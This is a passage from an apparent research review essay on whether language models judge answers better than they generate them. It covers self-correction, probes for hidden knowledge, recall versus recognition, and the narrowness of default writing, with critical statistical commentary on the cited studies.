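An effect can be real without reaching statistical significance. Even LLaMA-2 70B's gain of 2.2 points on 1,319 math problems was not significant, but the four models that Jiang and colleagues single out as among the strongest improved in 14 of their 15 comparisons. It seems likely that strong models had a real but small advantage, usually of one or two points, while many weaker ones had none.

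Self-correction, in which a model criticizes its answer and then rewrites it, depends on much the same ability. Jiang and colleagues repeated five earlier experiments that had reported gains from it. The models preferred their revised answers only 47% to 59% of the time. In one task, where the model had to write a sentence containing certain keywords, the score rose with each revision mainly because the sentences got longer. McAleese and colleagues note that self-correction has worked more clearly when the model gets additional information while correcting. An error message from running a program would be an example, but the improvement then comes only partly from the model's own judgment.

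Song and colleagues did find gains in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On math, the smallest models gained nothing with nearly every way of judging, while medium and large models consistently gained when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. When the verdict was a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in a model's original training.

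The gains were still modest. In one set of tests, Qwen-2 72B gained 2.1 to 2.5 points with each of three ways of judging, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. These figures may be slightly high because the researchers reported results for the cutoffs that worked best. The gains are about the same size as the one that Jiang and colleagues could not distinguish from chance, so the two papers' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. With 128 samples per question, Song and colleagues could detect much smaller effects than Jiang and colleagues could.

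Outside math, the results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Model | Accuracy before filtering | Change after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Qwen-2 7B | 29.1% | +0.8 points |
| Factual questions | Qwen-2 72B | 41.5% | +0.3 points |
| Small sudokus | Qwen-2 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| Small sudokus | Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | +17.0 points |

Song and colleagues expected the result on factual questions, because there are no steps to check and a model that hasn't learned the fact has little basis for judging an answer. The Sudoku result is more surprising, because most models gained nothing even though the rules make checking a solution far easier than finding one. The largest model nearly tripled its accuracy. Checking a 4-by-4 grid still means going through its rows, columns and boxes without a mistake, and a model that can't do that won't benefit from the easier task.

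Repeating the process doesn't steadily improve the models. When Song and colleagues trained models on the answers that passed their own filter, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Pass@k rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, possibly because the filter was removing rare but correct answers.

### Why the choice often fails

A model can't gain by choosing among its samples if they are all right or all wrong. This may partly explain Jiang and colleagues' result, because they sampled at a fairly low temperature and many of their sets may have had little variety. But they also tried replacing each wrong candidate on the trivia questions with the right answer to some other question, which made it easy to reject, and models then chose far better than chance. The replacement added no right answers, so the original sets must often have contained a right answer that the model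 failed to pick.

Selection was therefore difficult partly because of the wrong answers themselves. They came from the same model, and whatever made the model likely to write a wrong answer may also make it likely to choose that answer when judging. A similar change to the math problems, multiplying or dividing wrong answers by 100, also improved selection.

Better judges can often pick out right answers that a model misses when it checks its own work. Saad-Falcon and colleagues took 100 samples per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four tests of math, science and general knowledge. On average, the first sample was right 68.4% of the time, and at least one of the 100 was right on 91.9% of questions. Having the model check its own answers barely changed accuracy, which stayed within 0.6 points of the first sample's on every test. Weaver, their system for combining 33 other judges, reached 87.7%,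 which cut the gap to 91.9% from about 24 points to 4.

Three of the four tests were multiple-choice, so lucky guesses inflate the 91.9%. Those guesses don't explain Weaver's advantage over self-checking, since both chose from the same answers. But Weaver's judges may have known more than Llama about the questions, in which case their success doesn't show that Llama had any unused ability to judge.

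Song and colleagues varied the judge and the generator separately. More capable judges produced larger gains on the same set of answers, but the gains from a given judge were smaller when the generator was more capable, presumably because its mistakes were harder to spot. When a single model improves at both judging and generating, these effects counteract each other, which may be why the absolute gap showed no steady trend with model size.

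Reasoning before giving a verdict can also improve a model's judgments, although it helps some models much more than others. Jiang and colleagues found that adding worked reasoning to the examples in the prompt hardly changed the results for LLaMA-2 chat models. On math, those models had already seen such reasoning and still chose badly. Models trained to reason at length benefit more. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, on checking the steps of difficult proofs. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its score, which combined how well it accepted right steps and rejected wrong ones, from 61 to 75. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments made no meaningful difference.

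Jiang and colleagues also suspected that training models to predict the next token makes them better at writing answers than at choosing among them. Flan-T5 XXL and Flan-UL2, which were trained with a different objective, gained 4 to 6 points on trivia and TruthfulQA by choosing among their own answers. Their training data also differed from that of the other models, so the objective may not be the cause.

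### Reasoning models as judges

Pandit and colleagues tested how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 could judge their own solutions to 80 recent problems from mathematical Olympiads and similar contests. Experts graded 200 of the solutions step by step, counting a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake. Of the 1,860 steps, 58% were right. Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had got right when solving the problem. Pandit and colleagues concluded that verifying tends to be easier than solving.

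That comparison sets a low bar. Let $s$ be the share of steps that are right, $t$ the share of right steps that the judge accepts and $r$ the share of wrong steps that it rejects. The difference between judging and solving is

$$\bigl[s\,t + (1-s)\,r\bigr] - s = (1-s)\,r - s\,(1-t)$$

Judging accuracy is therefore higher than the share of right steps whenever the model rejects more wrong steps than right ones. If 58% of steps are right, a judge that accepts 95% of the right steps and rejects only 10% of the wrong ones still scores 59.3%. A judge that accepts every step scores 58%.

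Balanced accuracy, measured on solutions by all three models, is more informative. On individual steps, GPT-5 reached 86.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 70.6%. Claude's scores imply that it accepted about 97% of right steps but caught only 44% of wrong ones. Weaker models showed this pattern more strongly, and some accepted nearly everything. GPT-5 was clearly doing more than accepting most answers, since its balanced accuracy on whole solutions was 89.7%.

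Gemini was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. GPT-5 also had the most trouble catching Gemini's errors, so part of the effect is probably due to the errors being harder to catch. Self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own text, could explain the rest.

Newer models do about as well on proofs by other models. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models on Olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open models were more likely to accept flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated the faulty argument and approved it, or filled in a missing step themselves and didn't count the gap as an error.

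A model's verdict depends on the prompt, just as its answer does. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, because it made the model reject many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues then searched for better prompts and found 12 that together let gpt-oss-120B catch 137 of 140 errors. They take this as evidence that smaller models already have most of the ability the task requires.

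This is pass@k applied to judging, since an error counts as caught if any one of the 12 prompts finds it. The researchers required the judge to identify the right error, so lucky rejections didn't count. But some of the prompts also rejected more than a third of correct proofs, so a user who trusted every objection would discard many correct proofs. A later version used 12 judgments from eight prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight judgments were favorable. It raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs. This is better evidence of usable ability because the judge also had to accept correct proofs.

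The evidence for models as judges has therefore grown stronger since 2024, at least in mathematics. Models like GPT-5 can find many of the errors in their own proofs, which most of the models in the earlier studies probably could not do. It is less clear how often they can pick out a better answer than the one they gave. Pandit and colleagues collected one solution per model for each problem, so their models had no alternatives to choose from. Naik and colleagues used proofs from existing collections. As the invented judges showed, a judge can give highly accurate verdicts and still gain nothing by choosing among answers. For code, the evidence from McAleese and colleagues is older and concerns a specially trained critic. The gains on proofs also may not carry over to questions whose answers have no steps to check.

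Training may explain why models have often been worse at judging solutions than at solving problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on math. They rewarded one version for solving problems and the other only for judging its own solutions correctly. The table shows how well each version judged another model's solutions, and its own average accuracy on six math tests.

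| Model size | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | **62.3%** | 20.2% | **21.7%** |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | **65.7%** | 28.5% | **29.5%** |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | **69.5%** | **38.9%** | 38.4% |

Training the models to solve problems did not reliably make them better judges, although it helped the largest one. They solved problems about as well after being trained to judge as after being trained to solve. The 7B model trained to judge needed only about a quarter as many tokens per problem as the 7B model trained to solve. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that it had learned when a check was useful. They cite earlier analyses which found that much of the apparent self-checking in models' reasoning has little effect on the final answer.

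This kind of training gives the default output some of the benefit of judging. But unlike in the training on a model's own probable answers, the rewards came from an answer key, so the improvement could come from what the models learned from the key as well as from their existing ability to judge.

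## Facts that models recognise but do not state

Factual questions have no steps to check, and Song and colleagues found that a large model gained only 0.3 points by filtering its own answers to them. But that model could choose only among answers it had written. Models are much better at recognising the right answer when someone else supplies it, and several studies since 2025 have tried to measure the difference.

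### Knowledge as a ranking

In *Inside-Out*, the study that asked about the Volvo B58, Gekhman and colleagues argue that a single answer is poor evidence of what a model knows, since it depends on the decoding method and the wording of the question. They measure knowledge by ranking instead. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and count how often the correct answer gets the higher score:

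$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

A model has a different $K$ for each way of scoring answers. It has *hidden knowledge* if a score based on its internal activity gives a higher average $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities. The study compared a probe with the validator score and with the sequence probability, both raw and adjusted for length. Here are the scores for the Volvo question:

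| Answer | Sequence probability | Adjusted for length | Validator | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

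Pairing each of the two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Sequence probability ranks "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" above "Volvo", so one fewer pair is ranked correctly. The validator score ranks "Volvo" above two wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above three. It also ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as correct. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

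A perfect $K$ does not show that the scores themselves are sensible. The probe gave all six answers less than a 50% chance of being correct, so it would have rejected both correct ones if used as a yes-or-no test. The scores for "Volvo" and "BMW Group" differ by only 0.015.

The full study covered Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label represents a musician. For each question, the team collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1, and added the right answer from the source database if it was missing. Another model then labeled every answer as correct or incorrect. (Simple text matching would have missed 60–81% of the correct answers, because they were worded differently.)

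The probe had the highest average $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its score was 40% higher than the best output-based score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These are relative differences, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The best output-based score was always the validator score, so the models already showed more knowledge when judging answers than when producing them, and the probe found more knowledge than either.

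A large gap in $K$ doesn't lead to much better answers. The next table shows the accuracy of different methods for choosing one answer from the 1,000 samples.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
| Highest sequence probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the right answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% |
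| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% |

Gemma had the largest average gap in $K$ but gained only one point over greedy decoding. Moving a right answer from the bottom of the ranking to the middle raises $K$ but doesn't change the top answer. The fourth row, where the right answer was supplied, also helps explain why Song and colleagues found so little. Average accuracy with the probe rose from 23.7% to 32.0%, so much of what the models could recognize never appeared among their samples.

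### Right answers missing from 1,000 samples

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the wrong ones, the probe ranked it first for about one in six of these questions, or 9% of all questions.

They also report that in 7.2% of cases, no sample was correct, the right answer had a sequence probability below 1%, and the probe ranked every pair correctly. The probability condition can't account for much of the difference between 9% and 7.2%, because an answer with a probability of 1% would be missing from all 1,000 samples only about once in 23,000 tries. The two figures probably count the cases in slightly different ways.

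Luck is a poor explanation for either figure. The team's counts imply more than 200 different answers per marriage question, so a random ranking would put the right one first less than 0.5% of the time. But a probe can succeed in other ways without reading the model's knowledge.

### How far to trust a probe

It seems unlikely that the probe learned the facts from its training labels. The team removed the test questions from the training set, and for marriages they also ensured that the person asked about in one set was never the answer in the other. Cutting the training set from 2,000 questions to 1,000 hardly changed the results, but it should have made a probe that relied on memorized facts worse.

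A probe can also learn to detect something other than correctness, such as whether a question is easy for the model. When a model answers questions in the ordinary way, it gets mostly the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong, so a probe trained on those answers might learn only to detect easy questions. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained their probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding, and paired each right answer with a wrong one to the same question. Measuring $K$ within each question is a further safeguard, because detecting that a question is easy doesn't help the probe rank its answers.

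However, this training set may have created a new cue. The right answers in it all matched the database's spelling exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which often produces odd text. The probe could therefore have learned to score neatly formatted names higher. This could explain some of the test result, because the added right answer also came from the database and its competitors came from the model. A bias towards probable text can't explain the result, since the model gave these answers a very low probability. Adding a wrong name from the same database, such as somebody else's spouse, and measuring how often the probe ranks it first would be a good check.

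The comparison also favors the probe. It was trained on thousands of labeled answers, and the team picked the layer of the model that worked best on a separate set of questions, while the validator score came from one prompt with no training. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat *every* possible output-based score, and no study can test them all. As noted earlier, one change of prompt lowered a model's balanced accuracy on proofs by 27 points, so a better prompt might well narrow the 40% gap.

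Calderon and colleagues, who include three of the *Inside-Out* researchers, say it is an open question whether methods based on internal activity reliably show what a model has stored. They cite a 2025 critique, *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle*, in which Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a model's internal signals of truth depend on superficial resemblance to text the model has seen before. If so, a probe might work on familiar phrasings and fail on others. *Inside-Out* doesn't settle this, because it used only one phrasing per question.

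Even a perfectly reliable probe of this kind would measure recognition, since it can only rate answers that someone has already proposed.

### Stored facts that models can't recall

Calderon and colleagues used a different method that needs no access to a model's internals. They asked whether a model gives a wrong answer because it never stored the fact (an "empty shelf") or because it can't retrieve it (a "lost key").

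The researchers built a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with several tasks. To test *encoding*, they gave the model the article's opening up to just before the fact, typically about 100 words. One article begins by saying that three former members of Friends Again and a bassist formed the Scottish band Love and Money in Glasgow in 1985. The model had to supply the bassist's name, Bobby Paterson, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the same text. A fact counted as encoded if, with thinking off, more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were right.

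To test *recall*, they asked four questions without providing the article. Two asked for the bassist, in different words, and two asked for the band that Paterson had formed with the others. A model counted as recalling the fact if it got more than half of its answers right on each of the four questions. They collected eight answers per task from each of 13 models, with and without thinking. The table shows results as shares of all facts.

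| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they encoded but failed to recall 26–34% of all facts, and with thinking this fell to 11–12%. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5 on every measure in the table. Among the Gemma models, increasing the size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts that were not encoded from 85% to 23%, but raised the share that were encoded but not recalled.

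Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passes all of four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would appear to encode 99% of facts and recall only 66%, even though the article made no difference. Real tasks about the same fact aren't independent, so the distortion should be smaller. GPT-5's results give a better idea of its size. GPT-5 failed the full recall test on about 35% of the facts it had encoded. If we count only the two questions in the same direction as the article, it failed on 17%, which is about half as many but still a lot of stored facts.

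Recall was much worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3% in the second. For the strongest models, recalling rare facts now seems harder than storing them, though researchers had often attributed errors on these facts to a lack of storage capacity.

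Reversed questions show a similar pattern. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the article's direction and 74% when asked in the reverse direction. But when the models had four options to choose from, reversed questions were easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions and have trouble only recalling it in reverse.

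I put less weight on the multiple-choice result, because the options can help a model guess the answer. The reversed question about Paterson mentions three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options for the band he formed is Friends Again. A model can rule that option out without knowing anything about him.

### Whether the article gives the answer away

The encoding test has a similar problem, since a hundred words about a Scottish band might let a model guess a fact it never stored. The team tried to prevent this by having a model select only facts that were hard to guess from the preceding text, then running three more checks, which only 36% of the candidates passed. Gemma 3 1B was given the same articles and completed only 14% of the facts, which also suggests that they were hard to guess.

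Larger models are presumably also better guessers, so this doesn't rule out guessing by GPT-5, but there is some indirect evidence against it. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models had failed to recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts that weren't encoded. If the encoding test measured only how well a model guesses from an article, it probably wouldn't predict so well which questions the model could answer without the article after some thought. A more direct test would use articles about events after the model's training ended, because any facts it completed there would have to be guesses or inferences.

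This study and *Inside-Out* may have found the same thing. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge which seems visible only inside a model may be something the model can state in the right context, such as the Wikipedia article. Nobody has shown that a better prompt would succeed in the cases where 1,000 samples failed, but those samples don't rule this out because they all came from the same short prompt.

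### Why thinking helps with simple facts

It isn't obvious why thinking should help a model recall who played bass in a band. It may just make the model's answers more varied, so that at least one is more likely to be right. Calderon and colleagues found that this doesn't explain the gains of GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which also became more consistently right. It may explain the gains of the larger Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in thinking. When asked to reason step by step, these models were more likely to get at least one of eight answers right, but less likely to get nearly all of them right.

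In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, taking up to 100 samples per question. Thinking raised pass@k throughout, and the gain was often larger at high $k$. For Qwen on one set of questions, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of $k$. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern for reinforcement learning on math, where the advantage disappeared as $k$ grew. At least within 100 samples, thinking lets a model produce correct answers that it hardly ever gives otherwise.

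The gains didn't seem to come from breaking hard questions into parts. About 90% of the questions in one set needed only a single fact, and the more complex ones benefited no more than the simple ones. (There were few complex questions, so this comparison is imprecise.)

Some of the benefit comes from extra computation, as the experiment with repeated "Let me think" showed. On a second set of questions, this filler raised first-try accuracy from 45.7% to 55.4%. On the first set, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined. In the paper's example, Gemini was asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It said 2019 without thinking and gave the correct year, 2018, with long filler. This single example is weak evidence, because the model could easily have guessed a neighboring year by luck.

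The content of the thinking also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini had mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave the answer, and put the rest in the prompt. This worked better than meaningless text of similar length, whether thinking was on or off. On the second set of questions, the short list of facts did as well as full thinking when the model read it in thinking mode. They call this effect *factual priming*, by analogy with how one idea makes related ideas easier for people to recall.

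The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer's name could still appear elsewhere in the list. When it did, the model only had to recognise the right name among several. This could be part of how thinking works in general, since a model that lists candidates before answering turns a recall question into a recognition question, which models are better at.

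Priming with false facts may make a model's answers less accurate. The team used a version of Gemini with web search to check the facts in each piece of thinking. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the team also compared thinking with and without false facts on the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate with correct ones and got lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. They expected a slope of 1 if false facts did no harm.

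That control is weaker than it looks, because noise in the rate on the horizontal axis also flattens a regression line. Some groups had as few as ten pieces of thinking. If every group were that small and the true rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, an ordinary regression would give a slope of about 0.83 even if there were no harm. Most groups were probably larger, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

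Models also don't think about facts as well as they could. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Ma and Hewitt gave four reasoning models trivia and general-knowledge questions. The models recalled more when told to think step by step, though they needed no such instruction for math. Reinforcement learning on factual questions also improved recall. However, when Davidson and colleagues raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, the share of facts it could state stayed at 45%. They didn't compare thinking with no thinking, and their facts were numbers such as lottery draws and closing share prices, for which there may be few related facts to recall.

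### How training separates recognition from recall

To study where the gap comes from, Davidson and colleagues also invented 150 facts and taught them to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used invented facts because nobody outside the companies that train commercial models knows how often a given fact appeared in the training data. One invented fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained the models on ten differently worded sentences for each fact and left the test questions out of the training data.

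All the models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. For a while, a model could accept the right cure and reject wrong ones well above chance but almost never name the cure. This gap closed with more training in most models, but it lasted throughout training in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, which developers normally watch, fell steadily and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

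The researchers then continued training the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and leveled off well above zero. So a model that recognizes a fact but can't state it may have only half learned it, or may have partly forgotten it.

In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to each fact with a new one and trained the models on that. The models then stated the new answer but still accepted the old one, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. The two answers don't always contradict each other, since a disease can have two cures and the models weren't trained on any statement that the old one had stopped working.

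Song charts are a stricter test because only one song can hold a given position in a given week. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models were worse at rejecting a song that held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The difference faded as the gap between the weeks grew to five. The correct answer for a given week never changed, so this looks more like confusion between similar facts than a failure to discard an outdated one.

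Familiarity could explain much of this. Perhaps a model accepts "Hoibalbali" because it has seen that name next to "Blue Striped Axzazari", whatever the sentence said about them. We would then expect recognition to come early, and an old answer would still be familiar after an update. To check that the models weren't accepting Hoibalbali everywhere, the researchers asked whether it cures malaria. But a model that relied on familiarity would also pass that test, since it had never seen Hoibalbali and malaria together. Asking whether Hoibalbali *causes* Blue Striped Axzazari would better distinguish familiarity with the pair from knowledge of how they are related.

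### How much of the gap is guessing

Davidson and colleagues' test of GPT 5.4 on basketball scores shows how much guessing adds to results on yes-or-no questions. The model stated the right score for 50% of the games. When asked whether given scores were right, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the false ones.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, and Alice is right. They ask the model about each score separately. If the two verdicts are independent, the probabilities multiply:

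| The model accepts | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both scores | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Neither score | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

The verdicts may well not be independent, since both concern the same game. Depending on how they are related, the model could accept only Alice anywhere from 68% to 80% of the time, and only Bob up to 12% of the time. If Alice and Bob toss a coin whenever the model accepts both or neither, Alice wins 84% of the time however the verdicts are related.

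That 84% looks far better than the 50% for stating the score, but the coin alone would give Alice 50%. A simple correction assumes that the model either recognizes the right score or guesses. If it recognizes a share $r$, then

$$r + \frac{1-r}{2} = 0.84, \qquad r = 0.68$$

After we correct for guessing, the model recognizes about 68% of the scores and states 50%. The gap of 18 percentage points, give or take about 10, seems real, but guessing accounted for about half of the 34-point gap we saw before the correction.

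Partial knowledge probably explains some of the rest. The false scores were wrong by 1 to 10 points, so a model that has learned only that a team scored about 100 can reject 110 without being able to state 103. Similarly, a model that has learned only that a novelist wrote in Portuguese can rank the right name above an English one, which raises $K$. It is less likely to rank the right name first among 200 candidates, because many of its own wrong answers would presumably be Portuguese names too. The 9% and 7.2% figures from *Inside-Out* are therefore better evidence of knowledge of a specific fact than the 40% gap is, provided the probe wasn't just picking out tidy names.

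## Judging writing and advice, where there is no answer key

Researchers can check a model's rating of a math solution against the right answer. A short story or a piece of advice has no right answer, so researchers have to compare the model's ratings with those of people or other models, whose ratings also depend on their preferences. So when a model rates another text above its default output, it is hard to tell whether that text is better.

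### How narrow default writing is

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. The researchers scored the similarity of each pair of answers, with a maximum of 1, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

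These numbers overstate the convergence. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which makes their embeddings similar even if the ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt also had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither study collected answers from people, who might also repeat one another.

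A count of ideas is easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models write 50 metaphors each about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. Other responses compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier, so the models produced alternatives without any special prompt. However, many of these alternatives came from five models that often gave several metaphors in one response. Among responses with only one metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river.

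### Why post-training narrows it

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the human ratings used in post-training. They argue that people prefer familiar text even when it is no better, and that the reward $r$ therefore contains a bonus for text that the base model finds probable:

$$r(a) = r_{\text{true}}(a) + \alpha \log P_{\text{before}}(a \mid q)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for a model trained on preferences gives

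$$P_{\text{after}}(a \mid q) \propto P_{\text{before}}(a \mid q)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(a)/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so training has the same effect on them as power sampling with an exponent of $1 + \alpha/\beta$. Suppose a base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, the exponent is 5, and the trained model tells the first joke 92% of the time.

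Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated as equally correct. Raters tended to find the more probable answer in a pair more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

This shows that raters like typical text, but they may have good reason to, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and the clearer one may also be more predictable. The estimates used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, so the estimates don't show how large the exponent is in practice.

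Some habits have a more specific source. *Elara* is a common character name in stories by Google's Gemma models, and *Elias* is common in stories by several other models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's stories about Elias and lighthouses to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A bias in human ratings isn't needed to explain this habit.

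Post-training can make a model repeat itself even when the task calls for variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when every option should have been equally likely, models returned the same one in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, one option was over a million times as probable as another, and it would still be about 1,000 times as probable at a temperature of 2.

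### Asking for several answers at once

The same models could often describe the distribution they failed to sample from. Zhang and colleagues make use of this ability with a prompt that asks for five responses and the probability of each. One version asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10. When the researchers asked for US states one at a time, models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When asked for a distribution, Claude Sonnet 4 gave probabilities close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. (These are numbers that the model writes, not the sequence probabilities of its answers.)

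On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from ordinary requests. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety, and larger models benefited more.

More varied writing isn't necessarily better. For poems, two versions of the method came close to the best trade-off between variety and quality among the methods tested, but that could be true even if none of the new poems was better than the default one. Zhang and colleagues note that quality falls when the prompt asks for too many responses at once. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably increased variety, but they measured it with embeddings, which don't indicate quality.

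The extra variety would still help a user if the model could pick out the best response.

### How well ratings agree with people's

Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, and 25 people judge each of 500 pairs. They compared these human judgments with scores based on the probability a model assigned to the text, scores from reward models, and ratings by judge models. All three matched the human judgments less well when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed with one another.

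Part of that drop would occur even if the judge were just as good at close calls. Suppose a judge's rating equals an answer's true quality plus random noise, and that quality and noise vary equally. The correlation between rating and quality is then 0.71. If we keep only answers whose quality varies half as much, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the judge hasn't changed. The result therefore shows that models' ratings are least informative when answers are close in quality, as a model's own answers to one request often are, but it doesn't show that models have a special weakness with close calls.

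*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judge models with people on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. People chose the better response, or a tie, on five criteria, including naturalness, safety and overall quality. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human annotator's verdict 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched 66.0% of the time, largely because nearly all the safety verdicts were ties. On a measure that weights each possible verdict equally, Gemini scored 49.4, while always giving the most common verdict scored 28.3.

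So the judge shared some of people's preferences, but far from all of them. The benchmark has only one human preference for each pair and criterion, and people often disagree about such texts, so even an excellent judge would fall well short of 100% agreement. Asking the judges for reasons didn't consistently improve agreement. They could write explanations that supported their verdicts even when people had preferred the other response.

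### Choosing an answer regardless of who wrote it

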